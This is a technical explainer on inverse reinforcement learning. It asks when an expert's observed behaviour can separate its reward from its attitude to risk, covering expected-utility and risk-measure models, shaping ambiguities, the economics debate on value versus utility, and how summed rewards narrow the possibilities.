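# Identifying reward and risk attitude together in inverse reinforcement learning

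## What does it mean to identify a reward and a risk attitude from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent values from how it acts. An observer studies the recorded behaviour of a person or machine, called the expert, and looks for a reward that would explain it. A reward is a numerical score for situations and actions. Most of these methods assume that the expert maximises average total reward, but people often do not. For example, they buy insurance and go out of their way to avoid small chances of disaster. Without that assumption, the observer must infer both the reward and the expert's attitude to risk from the same behaviour.

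In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) told participants in a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. One driver stayed about six car lengths behind. This driver may dislike being close to the other car even when nothing happens, or may be happy to sit closer but give great weight to the rare occasion on which the leader brakes and the cars collide. Singh and colleagues inferred strong risk aversion, but the distance alone fits either explanation. If the car in front drove perfectly steadily, a driver who feared a collision would close the gap, while one who disliked closeness itself would stay back.

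### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the gap and the two speeds), a set of actions (brake, accelerate, hold), the dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the sum of rewards along it:

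$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. Some authors use $\gamma<1$ and let the process run forever, while others set $\gamma=1$ and stop it after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's policy, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return under a given reward. The inference requires an assumption about how the reward gives rise to the policy, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a behavioural model. The simplest is that the expert acts optimally. A common alternative is that the expert is noisy and takes better actions more often than worse ones.

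Estimating an expert's policy is a separate task from inferring the reward behind it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if the expert keeps revisiting every state, the observed frequencies of actions in each state converge to the policy. An observer can estimate the dynamics by counting too. The identification problem assumes that the policy and dynamics are known exactly and concerns which rewards could have produced that policy, so more data of the same kind cannot help.

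### Two ways to model an attitude to risk

A lottery that pays a return of 0 or 100 with equal chance has an average return of 50. A risk-neutral expert is indifferent between the lottery and a certain 50. A risk-averse expert prefers the certain 50 and would accept somewhat less in place of the lottery. A risk-seeking expert prefers the lottery and would give it up only for a certain return above 50.

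One way to model this is to bend the return before averaging it. The expert maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,U(G)\,\right],$$

where $U$ is an increasing function, the utility function. With $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$ the lottery has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain return of 25, so this expert is risk-averse. With $U(x)=x^2$ the lottery is worth as much as a certain return of about 71. In general a concave $U$ means risk aversion, a convex $U$ risk seeking and a linear $U$ risk neutrality. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, build their model of the expert on this expression. They note that $U$ plays no role when the dynamics are deterministic, since an increasing function leaves the ranking of certain returns as it was. An observer therefore learns about $U$ only where chance is involved. They also note that such an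 expert may act on past winnings: someone who already holds 1,000 euros may gamble on a further 150 or nothing, where someone with empty pockets would take a safe 50.

The other way keeps the returns unchanged but changes the weights used to average them. Work in this tradition usually uses costs, which are negative rewards, and a risk measure, which is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number. The best-known risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level $\kappa$ is the average cost over the worst fraction $\kappa$ of cases.

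Suppose that following closely leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes. In eight of them nothing happens and the cost is 0, in one the driver has to brake hard at a cost of 10, and in one the cars touch at a cost of 90. The average cost is 10. CVaR at level 0.2 is the average of the worst two outcomes, (10 + 90)/2 = 50. At level 0.1 it is 90, and at level 1 it is the average of all ten outcomes, 10. Now suppose that hanging back has a guaranteed cost of 25, because the driver is failing at the task. Different experts evaluate the choice as follows.

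| Expert | Following closely | Hanging back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 25 | close |
| Averages the squared cost (a concave $U$) | 820 | 625 | back |
| Uses CVaR at level 0.2 | 50 | 25 | back |
| Risk-neutral, with an extra cost of 20 for closeness itself | 30 | 25 | back |

An observer who sees only that the driver hangs back can rule out the expert in the top row and nobody else.

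CVaR belongs to a wider class, the coherent risk measures. Singh and colleagues define these by four axioms. A cost that is never higher must not count as riskier; adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk; doubling the cost doubles the risk; and the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks. On a finite set of outcomes, a classical theorem makes these axioms equivalent to a formula:

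$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

The expert evaluates an uncertain cost $Z$ by its highest average under any probability distribution in a set $\mathcal{P}$, called the risk envelope. The expert is risk-neutral if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst outcome if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution. For CVaR at level 0.2, the envelope contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most five times its true probability. In the example, the worst of these distributions puts probability 0.5 on each of the two bad outcomes, which again gives 50.

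Averaging CVaR at several levels with fixed weights gives a spectral risk measure. If an expert gives equal weight to the plain average and to CVaR at level 0.2, following closely is worth 30 to them, and they also hang back.

The two families can explain different behaviour, as Singh and colleagues illustrate with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, and drawing the winning colour pays 10 dollars. Most people prefer the known urn whether red or black wins. No utility function accounts for both preferences, because the prizes are the same and the person would have to believe that the unknown urn is less than half red and also less than half black. A risk envelope does account for them. If the person considers any share of red between 0.3 and 0.7 possible, the worst-case expected value of a bet on the unknown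 urn is 3 dollars for either colour, against 5 for the known urn. An observer who commits to one family is therefore making a substantive assumption about the expert.

### "Identified up to" and the feasible set

Behaviour rarely determines a unique reward, so we need to ask how the rewards that fit it differ. Skalse and Abate formalise this question. Let $f$ be the behavioural model, which maps each reward to the behaviour it produces, and let $T$ be a set of transformations of rewards. Then $f$ determines the reward up to $T$ if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when some transformation in $T$ turns one into the other. For instance, if a reward is identified up to positive scaling, unlimited data determine everything about it except its unit of measurement. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any reward with the right optimal policies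 is enough for someone who only wants the best policy in the same environment.

The feasible set contains every candidate consistent with the observed behaviour. A candidate may be a reward, a utility function, or a pair of the two. Suppose an expert chooses a certain return of 40 over the 50–50 lottery on 0 and 100, and the observer knows the returns and wants to recover the utility function $U$. Fix the scale by setting $U(0)=0$ and $U(100)=100$. The choice then implies that $U(40) \geq 50$, and every increasing function that meets these conditions is in the feasible set, whatever its values at 20 and 80. Lazzati and Metelli give a similar example in a two-step decision process, where one observed policy is consistent with a region of values for $U$ at returns of 1 and 1.5. Observing more choices can only remove candidates. The utility is identified if unlimited choices of the given kind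 remove all but one.

### What is already ambiguous for a risk-neutral expert

Even when the risk attitude is fixed in advance, behaviour does not determine a unique reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inherently ill-posed for this reason. In the extreme case, a constant reward fits any behaviour because, as Cao and colleagues remark, it makes every action optimal.

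The scale of the rewards and any constant added to them are the mildest ambiguities. Doubling every reward doubles every expected return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the expert is noisy, larger rewards also make its choices more consistent, so an observer who knew the noise level could infer the scale. The noise level is usually unknown, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, treats scale and noise as exchangeable. The same review notes that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. In a navigation task, for example, a bonus of 1 per step would encourage the traveller to take longer.

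Potential shaping is a much larger ambiguity. Choose any function $\Phi$ on the states, the potential, and replace the reward by

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\right].$$

Each step now adds the potential of the present state and subtracts the discounted expected potential of the next one. In the expected discounted return, these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. Every policy gains this same amount, so their ranking does not change. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the corresponding result for a noisy expert who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Shaping adds the same $\Phi(s)$ to the value of every action in a state, so the common factor $\exp(\Phi(s))$ cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

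For this noisy expert, shaping is also the only ambiguity if the noise level is known. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can pick any function $v$ on the states and find exactly one reward that yields both the observed policy and $v$ as the expert's long-run value. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and choosing $v$ supplies the other 10. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any values on any set of state–action pairs that the expert has zero probability of reaching. An observer learns less from an expert who never errs. Skalse and Abate prove that such an expert's behaviour shows which actions are best in each state but not how much worse the others are.

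Another ambiguity arises when the reward can also depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate show that a risk-neutral expert's behaviour does not change when reward moves between possible next states, provided that the average for each state and action stays the same. Such an expert is indifferent between an action that pays 50 for certain and one that pays 0 or 100 on the toss of a coin. A risk-averse expert prefers the certain 50, as in the lottery above. Rewards that are equivalent under risk neutrality can therefore lead to different behaviour once the expert cares about spread, so the transformations that leave behaviour unchanged have to be worked out separately for each model of risk attitude.

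### Three learning problems

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three tasks for an observer who believes that the expert maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$: learning $U$ given the reward, learning the reward given $U$, and learning both.

They study the task with a known reward, which they call utility learning, both for its own applications and as a step towards the joint task. Even when the reward is known, the policy from a single environment does not determine $U$. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) described the analogous question for coherent risk measures as largely unresolved. Its method avoids the question by assuming that the true risk attitude is in a finite list of candidates.

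Learning the reward given $U$ covers ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where $U$ is linear. The counterpart for experts who distort probabilities is learning the reward given a risk measure. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a probability distribution for the reward of each state and action, and train a risk-averse policy alongside it. They fix the risk measure before each run, by default as CVaR at level 0.05, so the risk attitude is an input to their method.

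Learning both is the subject here. Lazzati and Metelli call it the "most interesting and challenging" of the three because it assumes the least. The feasible set now consists of pairs:

$$\left\{ (r, U) \;:\; \pi \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}\left[U\left(\textstyle\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right)\right] \right\}.$$

Some pairs in this set differ only in their units. Doubling every reward and replacing $U(x)$ with $U(x/2)$ describes the same expert, so a convention about units removes the duplicate. But the driver's feasible set also contains a pair with a high penalty for closeness and a linear $U$, and another with a low penalty and a strongly concave $U$. No choice of units turns one into the other, and they predict different driving behind a steadier car. Identifying reward and risk attitude together means having observations that exclude one of these two pairs.

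## Why can one-off choices not separate a curved reward from aversion to risk?

The simplest expert acts only once. Each action $a$ leads to an outcome $s$ with probability $p(s \mid a)$, the outcome has reward $r(s)$, and the expert takes the action with the highest expected utility

$$\sum_s p(s \mid a)\, U(r(s)).$$

The reward and the utility function enter this sum only through the composite $u(s) = U(r(s))$, also written $U \circ r$. Now take any strictly increasing function $\varphi$, replace every reward $r(s)$ by $\varphi(r(s))$, and replace $U$ by a utility function that first undoes the change:

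$$U\big(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(r(s)))\big) = U(r(s)).$$

The pairs $(r, U)$ and $(\varphi \circ r,\; U \circ \varphi^{-1})$ therefore give every lottery the same expected utility. Even watching the expert choose between every possible pair of lotteries would give an observer no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Suppose an expert is indifferent between getting outcome B for certain and a lottery with a 63.2% chance of outcome A and a 36.8% chance of nothing. Let the reward be 100 for A and 0 for nothing. If the expert is risk-neutral, B has a reward of 63.2. If the expert's utility is $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$, the lottery has an expected utility of 6.32, and B must have a reward of 40, since $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$. If it is $U(x)=x^2$, which means the expert likes risk, B has a reward of about 79.5. Applying $\varphi(x) = x^2/100$ to the rewards in the risk-neutral explanation gives the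 rewards in the square-root one.

Adding more outcomes does not separate the explanations. Suppose the expert is also indifferent between an outcome C and a 20% chance of A. Each explanation then assigns C a different reward, but they all predict the same choice between two new lotteries, one giving an equal chance of B or C and the other a 45% chance of A.

| Utility function | Reward of B | Reward of C | Expected utility, B or C | Expected utility, 45% chance of A | Predicted choice |
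|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 63.2 | 20 | 41.6 | 45 | chance of A |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 40 | 4 | 4.16 | 4.5 | chance of A |
| $x^2$ | 79.5 | 44.7 | 4,160 | 4,500 | chance of A |

Choices between lotteries determine the composite $u$, up to its unit and zero point. The observer can recover it by finding, for each outcome, the chance of A that the expert would accept in exchange. But any reward that ranks the outcomes in the same order as $u$ can be paired with some increasing $U$ to produce the same $u$, so the choices determine only the order of the rewards. One such reward is $u$ itself, paired with a linear $U$, so no set of one-off choices by an expected-utility expert can refute the assumption of risk neutrality.

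Knowing whether the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking bounds the reward of B. If $U$ is concave and its scale is fixed by $U(0)=0$ and $U(100)=100$, then $U(x) \geq x$ for $x$ between 0 and 100, so the reward of B is at most 63.2. It could still be any value between 0 and 63.2.

### Long problems with the same confound

A longer problem is no better if all of the reward arrives at the end. Imagine a mountaineer who spends a week choosing routes and waiting out storms, and who cares only about the point finally reached. With a fixed horizon $T$, a policy $\pi$ matters only through the probabilities that it gives to the final states, and its value is

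$$\sum_s P_\pi(s_T = s)\, U(r(s)).$$

Each policy is a lottery over final states, so the substitution with $\varphi$ works as before. Observing more decisions still constrains only the composite of reward and risk attitude.

The fixed horizon matters if the expert discounts. When episodes can end at different times, the return is $\gamma^T r(s_T)$, and an observer who knows $\gamma$ learns something from how the expert trades reward against delay. An observer who does not know $\gamma$ still faces part of the confound, because for positive rewards, squaring every reward, squaring $\gamma$ and replacing $U(x)$ by $U(\sqrt{x})$ leaves every expected utility unchanged.

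Any problem in which $U$ applies to the return can be put in this end-loaded form. Lazzati and Metelli describe the construction, which comes from Bäuerle and Rieder's work on planning. It adds the reward collected so far to the state, gives no reward until the last step, and then gives $U$ of the total. With $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$, an expert who has collected 16 receives 4. A risk-neutral expert in the new problem behaves exactly like the risk-averse expert in the old one. An observer who allows rewards to depend on the running total can therefore always explain the expert's behaviour without risk aversion. To separate reward from risk attitude, the observer must at least assume that reward depends only on the current state and action, not on the running total.

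### A utility for each step

Some models apply the utility function to the reward of each step instead of to the return. The expert then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, U(r(s_t,a_t))\right].$$

This is an ordinary risk-neutral problem whose reward is the composite $U \circ r$. Risk-neutral inverse reinforcement learning can recover at most this composite, and usually only up to potential shaping. Kang identifies a favourable case, in which the per-step reward depends only on the state and only a constant potential produces a shaping term that is the same for every action. The behaviour of a noisy expert with a known noise level then determines the composite up to an added constant. But the composite can still be split into a reward and a utility function in as many ways as in a one-off choice.

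When rewards arrive over several steps, a concave per-step utility reflects both aversion to risk and a preference for steady rewards. With $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and no discounting, a reward of 10 on each of two days has a total utility of 6.3, while 20 on one day and 0 on the other has a total utility of 4.5. The expert therefore prefers the even stream, although nothing is uncertain.

*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) uses a model of this kind to help an automated adviser infer an investor's preferences from past decisions. In the discrete-time version, the investor's utility at each step is $U_\theta(R(s,a))$. The adviser knows the reward $R$ and the dynamics, and has to estimate the utility parameters $\theta$ and the investor's discount factor. In one simulation, the investor gets utility $1-\exp(-\theta c)$ from consuming an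 amount $c$, with $\theta = 2$ and a discount factor of 0.3. The algorithm recovers both numbers within 100 iterations.

The simulation succeeds because consumption is already measured in known units. Cao, Wu and Xu also prove that the likelihood of the observed behaviour has zero slope at the true parameters and does not curve upwards there in any direction. The likelihood could still be flat in some directions, and it would be flat in one if $R$ were unknown, because changing $R$ by $\varphi$ and $U$ by $\varphi^{-1}$ leaves every action probability, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged.

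They do have an identification theorem, for a continuous-time model in which the investor divides wealth between a bond and a stock and decides how much to consume. The adviser sees the full policy and knows the interest rate $\rho_f$ and the stock's average growth $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$. Under smoothness and consistency conditions on the policy, it determines the utility of consumption, the utility of final wealth (both up to unit and zero point) and the discounting scheme. The simplest case shows how. If the investor consumes nothing along the way and has utility $x^\theta/\theta$ for final wealth $x$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the optimal share of wealth in the stock is

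$$\alpha = \frac{\mu - \rho_f}{\sigma^2 (1-\theta)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{\mu - \rho_f}{\alpha\,\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the stock grows 2 percentage points faster than the bond and has a volatility of 20%. An investor who keeps 75% in the stock then has $\theta = 1/3$. An adviser who wrongly believed the difference in growth to be 2.5 points would infer $\theta = 1/6$ from the same portfolio, so the adviser must know the market to infer $\theta$ correctly. In either version of the model, the adviser recovers utility as a function of money, but not how much of its curvature comes from the declining worth of extra money and how much from dislike of uncertainty. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes the general point about travel models that two methods can generate the same policy but attach different meanings to the reward.

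### Environments without chance

At the opposite extreme, the dynamics are deterministic and $U$ again applies to the return. As Lazzati and Metelli note, the utility function then does not affect the expert's choice, even if the expert can randomise, because a mixture of guaranteed returns is never worth more than the best of them. For example, an expert with $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and one with $U(x)=x^2$ take the same route through a maze.

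A small amount of randomness may not be enough to reveal the difference. Suppose one action pays 50 for certain, while another pays 60 but has probability $\varepsilon$ of failing and paying nothing. A risk-neutral expert takes the gamble if $\varepsilon$ is below 16.7%, while an expert with a square-root utility takes it only if $\varepsilon$ is below 8.7%. The two act differently only when $\varepsilon$ lies between these figures, so an observer who sees only environments where $\varepsilon$ is below 8.7% will never see them choose differently.

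An observer cannot use one-off choices without chance to learn the reward and then use lotteries to learn $U$. A choice between certain outcomes shows only which has the higher reward, and choices between lotteries already show that order. Longer problems without chance do not necessarily help either. Cao, Wu and Xu cite a finding by Cox, Hobson and Obłój that, under deterministic dynamics, infinitely many utility functions generate any given pattern of consumption.

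### Is there a value behind the utility?

One response is that there is nothing to separate. If no choice between lotteries distinguishes a reward of 40 with a square-root utility from a reward of 63.2 with a linear one, perhaps these are two notations for the same preferences, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Economists and decision theorists have debated this since well before inverse reinforcement learning existed. They ask whether people have a riskless value for outcomes distinct from their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the composite $u$ that choices between lotteries determine.

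Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, distinguish a curved reward from aversion to risk. Their example is a person who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The lottery offers four oranges on average, so the standard definition, due to Pratt and Arrow, makes this person risk-averse. But suppose that getting the first three oranges matters to the person as much as going from three to eight. The person then cares less about each further orange, and chance has had no effect on the decision. Dyer and Sarin call such a person "relatively risk neutral".

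To make this precise they introduce a value function $v$, which orders differences as well as outcomes: $v(w)-v(x)$ exceeds $v(y)-v(z)$ when the person's preference for $w$ over $x$ is stronger than the preference for $y$ over $z$. They then write $u(x) = U(v(x))$, the same composite as before with $v$ in the place of the reward. Differentiating twice and dividing gives

$$-\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)} \;=\; -\frac{v''(x)}{v'(x)} \;+\; v'(x)\left(-\frac{U''(v(x))}{U'(v(x))}\right).$$

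The left-hand side is the Pratt–Arrow measure of risk aversion, which an observer can obtain from choices between lotteries. It is the sum of a term for how quickly extra units lose value and a term for aversion to risk in value itself. The sum can be zero even when both terms are large, because they can cancel. For example, if someone judges every bet by its average payoff but their value grows only as $\sqrt{x}$, then $U(v)=v^2$, so they are attracted to risk in value.

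Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, pose the same question using money. A decision maker is indifferent between 1,500 dollars and an even chance of 5,000 dollars or nothing, which is 1,000 dollars less than the average payoff. Part of the gap may come from a feeling that the first 2,500 dollars are worth far more than the next 2,500, and part from being "nervous" about the gamble. They call these strength of preference and intrinsic risk aversion, and ask how much each contributes. Each contribution can be calculated using Dyer and Sarin's definitions. If the decision maker reports that going from 0 to 2,000 dollars is worth as much as going from 2,000 to 5,000, the value midpoint is 2,000. Declining value then accounts for 500 dollars of the gap, and aversion to risk for the other 500. If the reported midpoint were 1,500, declining value would account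 for the whole gap.

The difficulty is that the calculation depends on a report. Dyer and Sarin consider three ways to measure strength of preference:

- **Lotteries.** One can define the strength of a preference by the chances a person would accept for it. This makes $v$ equal to $u$ by definition and assumes away the risk attitude. Harsanyi held that this was right, whereas Ellsberg and Fishburn objected that the axioms for strength of preference contain no element of risk. Sarin, in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, works out when the definition is legitimate. The main condition is that a person's preference differences in one state of the world do not depend on what the options have in common in other states. According to Dyer and Sarin, the usual axioms of expected utility do not guarantee it.
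- **Willingness to pay.** If a person would pay as much to go from no oranges to three as to go from three to eight, the two steps have equal value. The method relies on choices, but it requires that the value of oranges and the value of money simply add up.
- **Introspection.** People can rate outcomes or compare differences directly. Dyer and Sarin concede that no observation of the person's choices can verify the answers.

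Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, collects classic objections to treating utility as a measure of how good an outcome is. Arrow wrote in 1951 that utilities derived from risky choices do not represent "some intrinsic amount of good in the outcome", and called measurable utility under certainty meaningless. Savage described riskless utility in 1954 as an almost obsolete notion, and in 1957 Luce and Raiffa listed reading utility as strength of preference among the fallacies about utility theory. On this view, choices between lotteries yield a function that predicts such choices, choices between certain outcomes yield an ordering, and there is nothing else to measure. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) connect economists' long reluctance to accept measurable utility with the conviction that choices override all other kinds of data.

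It is not entirely clear whether von Neumann and Morgenstern meant their utility to measure strength of preference. Fishburn notes in *Expected Utility* that their formula has the same form as the one Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738 but a radically different interpretation, because Bernoulli started from a riskless measure of utility and they did not. Allais and others concluded that they did mean strength of preference, because they wrote of comparing differences in utility. Wakker points to a footnote in which they say that they use such language only to make the discussion easier and that it is not part of the axiomatic system. He adds that they may have left room for a riskless interpretation to come later.

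There is some evidence that value and utility functions differ when measured by questionnaire. The field study *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* measured both for 253 farmers exposed to uncertain prices, in two consecutive years, and found them to be distinct. Wakker doubts that such differences prove much, and attributes them to unstable preferences, differences between the questioning methods, measurement error and the distortion of probabilities. He also objects that a theory with separate value and utility functions has the same known failures as expected utility and, most fundamentally, he doubts that anyone can observe the value function.

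But Wakker, unlike Arrow and Savage, wants a single utility that has meaning even without risk and applies in many contexts, as mass does in physics. He attributes the remaining risk attitude to the weights that people give to probabilities. In the earlier example, B could then be worth 40 to an expert who gives a 63.2% chance of A a weight of 0.4. His method uses choices to compare differences in utility in a way that these weights do not affect. However, it replaces the model of risk attitude rather than splitting $U \circ r$ within expected utility.

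*Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) works within expected utility and defines risk aversion from preference orderings alone. Its definitions agree with the Pratt–Arrow measure once outcomes are on an appropriate scale, which in general is not money. The separation depends on a scale other than the one derived from lotteries, as it does with Dyer and Sarin's value function.

Willingness to pay is the most useful of Dyer and Sarin's methods for an observer who sees only behaviour, because it obtains a scale of value from choices. A sceptic can still ask why the scale on which oranges and money add up should be the true measure of value. Inverse reinforcement learning settles this by assuming that the return is a sum of rewards over time, and most increasing functions $\varphi$ do not preserve sums.

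## Does adding up rewards over time separate the two?

Suppose the expert acts for a fixed number of steps $H$, collects a reward at each one, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,U\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

Let $G(\omega)$ be the total reward along a trajectory $\omega$. An observer who watches the expert choose between lotteries over trajectories can recover $U(G(\omega))$ for every trajectory, up to its unit and zero point. A second pair $(r', U')$ explains the same choices only if its totals $G'$ rank the trajectories in the same order, ties included, which means that $G'(\omega) = \varphi(G(\omega))$ for some increasing function $\varphi$. When the expert acted only once, every increasing $\varphi$ gave a valid alternative. Now $G'$ must also be a sum of single-step rewards, which rules out most choices of $\varphi$.

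### How sums narrow down the reward

Suppose there are two steps, each of which gives a reward of 0, 1 or 3, and the expert can combine the rewards freely. The expert's utility is $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$. An observer wrongly believes that the highest reward is 3.5.

| Rewards in the two steps | True total | Total if the top reward is 3.5 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
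| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 and top | 3 | 3.5 | 1.73 |
| 1 and top | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| top and top | 6 | 7 | 2.45 |

Both columns of totals have the same order. The observer can therefore set $U'(3.5)=1.73$, $U'(4.5)=2$ and $U'(7)=2.45$, and will predict every choice correctly, including every choice between lotteries. Any top reward above 2 would work equally well. More generally, if two rewards induce the same preferences over trajectories, no amount of data on those preferences can distinguish them (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

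An observer who knows that the expert is risk-averse can narrow down the top reward. If it were 3.5, utility would have to rise by 0.21 per unit between totals of 2 and 3.5, and by 0.27 per unit between 3.5 and 4.5. A risk-averse expert's utility is concave, so it cannot become steeper as the total grows, and the observer can reject 3.5. The same check at the other totals leaves only top rewards between about 2.77 and 3.19.

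A third step lets the observer determine the top reward without assuming anything about the shape of $U$. The rewards 1, 1, 1 and the rewards 3, 0, 0 both add up to 3, so the expert is indifferent between them. If the top reward were 3.5, the totals would be 3 and 3.5, and no strictly increasing utility function gives both the same value. So once the observer fixes the other two rewards at 0 and 1, the top reward must be 3.

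The exact tie depends on the numbers chosen. If the top reward were 3.2, three steps would show only that it exceeds 3. In general, comparing $k$ steps at reward 1 with $m$ steps at the top reward shows whether the top reward is above or below $k/m$, where neither $k$ nor $m$ can exceed the number of steps available. Four steps place it between 3 and 4, and ten steps place it between 3 and 3.33. Sixteen steps produce an exact tie again, because five steps at 3.2 are worth the same as sixteen at 1.

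If the possible rewards fill a whole interval that includes 0, two steps are enough. Two actions with the same reward are interchangeable in any total, so the alternative reward must be a function of the true one, $r' = g(r)$. The requirement on the totals becomes

$$g(x) + g(y) = \varphi(x+y).$$

Setting $y=0$ gives $\varphi(x) = g(x)+g(0)$. Substituting this back gives $g(x+y) + g(0) = g(x) + g(y)$, so the function $h(x) = g(x)-g(0)$ satisfies $h(x+y) = h(x)+h(y)$. The only increasing functions with this property are positive multiples of $x$. Hence $r' = ar + b$ with $a>0$, and the alternative differs from the true reward only in its unit and an added constant.

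Because none of these comparisons between totals involves chance, an observer could learn the reward from choices between trajectories with certain outcomes and then learn $U$ from choices between lotteries. This was impossible when the expert acted only once. But it requires the expert to face many different combinations of rewards, and real environments offer only some of them.

### What sums leave open

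Summing rewards over time does not identify the unit of reward or a constant added to every step. Adding $b$ to the reward at each of the $H$ steps raises every total by $Hb$, and replacing $U(x)$ with $U(x-Hb)$ cancels the change.

The unit of reward matters for what an observer can say about risk aversion. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the exponential utility function

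$$U(x) = \frac{1-e^{-\beta x}}{\beta},$$

where a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion and a negative $\beta$ means risk seeking. To this expert, an uncertain return $G$ is worth as much as a certain return of

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right].$$

Rewards appear in the expectation only as the product $\beta r$. An expert with $\beta = 0.01$ values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 38, and one with $\beta = 0.1$ values an even chance of 0 or 10 at 3.8. If all of the first expert's rewards are ten times the second's, the two behave identically. An observer can therefore identify $\beta r$ from choices, but not whether the expert is mildly averse to risk over large rewards or strongly averse over small ones. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that changing the currency changes what a given $\beta$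 means. To compare the $\beta$ of two people, an observer needs a common unit for their rewards, such as money.

Other families of utility function behave differently. If $U(x)=x^\theta$, rescaling the rewards only multiplies $U$ by a constant, so an observer could learn $\theta$ without knowing the unit. But the zero point matters, because adding $b$ to every reward turns $\sqrt{x}$ into $\sqrt{x-Hb}$, which is not a power function. An observer can therefore identify the added constant too, but only by assuming that $U$ is a power function.

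Potential shaping, which changes the reward according to a function $\Phi$ of the state, can also survive when the dynamics limit which states follow each other. Skalse and colleagues define it with the next state that actually occurs:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$. One shift in $U$ absorbs this remainder if $\Phi$ has the same value in every starting state, as it does when the expert always starts in the same state.

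When the reward cannot depend on the next state, the shaping term has to use the expected potential of the next state, so the terms cancel only on average. Suppose all rewards are zero and an action leads with equal chance to state A, with potential 10, or state B, with potential −10. All other potentials are zero. The expected potential of the next state is zero, so the first step still has no reward. Leaving A then gives a reward of −10 and leaving B gives 10, which turns a guaranteed total of 0 into an even chance of −10 or 10. This makes the action worse for a risk-averse expert but not for a risk-neutral one.

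### Why past reward affects the next choice

A curved $U$ also makes the expert's choices depend on past reward. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a safe 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. Suppose the gamble succeeds 40% of the time and $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$.

| Already earned | Utility of the safe 50 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
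| 0 euros | 7.07 | 4.90 | safe |
| 1,000 euros | 32.40 | 32.54 | gamble |

The state and the available actions are the same in both rows. The square root curves sharply near zero but is almost straight between 1,000 and 1,150, so the richer person acts almost as if risk-neutral and takes the gamble for its higher average of 60 euros.

For a risk-neutral expert, past reward adds the same amount to the expected return of every action, so it cannot change which action is best. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, action and step. If an expert reliably acts differently in the same state at the same step after earning different amounts, an observer can rule out risk neutrality, whatever the reward function is. The one exception is an expert who is indifferent between the actions and uses the past to break the tie. Fatigue or habit could also make a person's choices depend on the past,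 so the observer has to rule these out separately.

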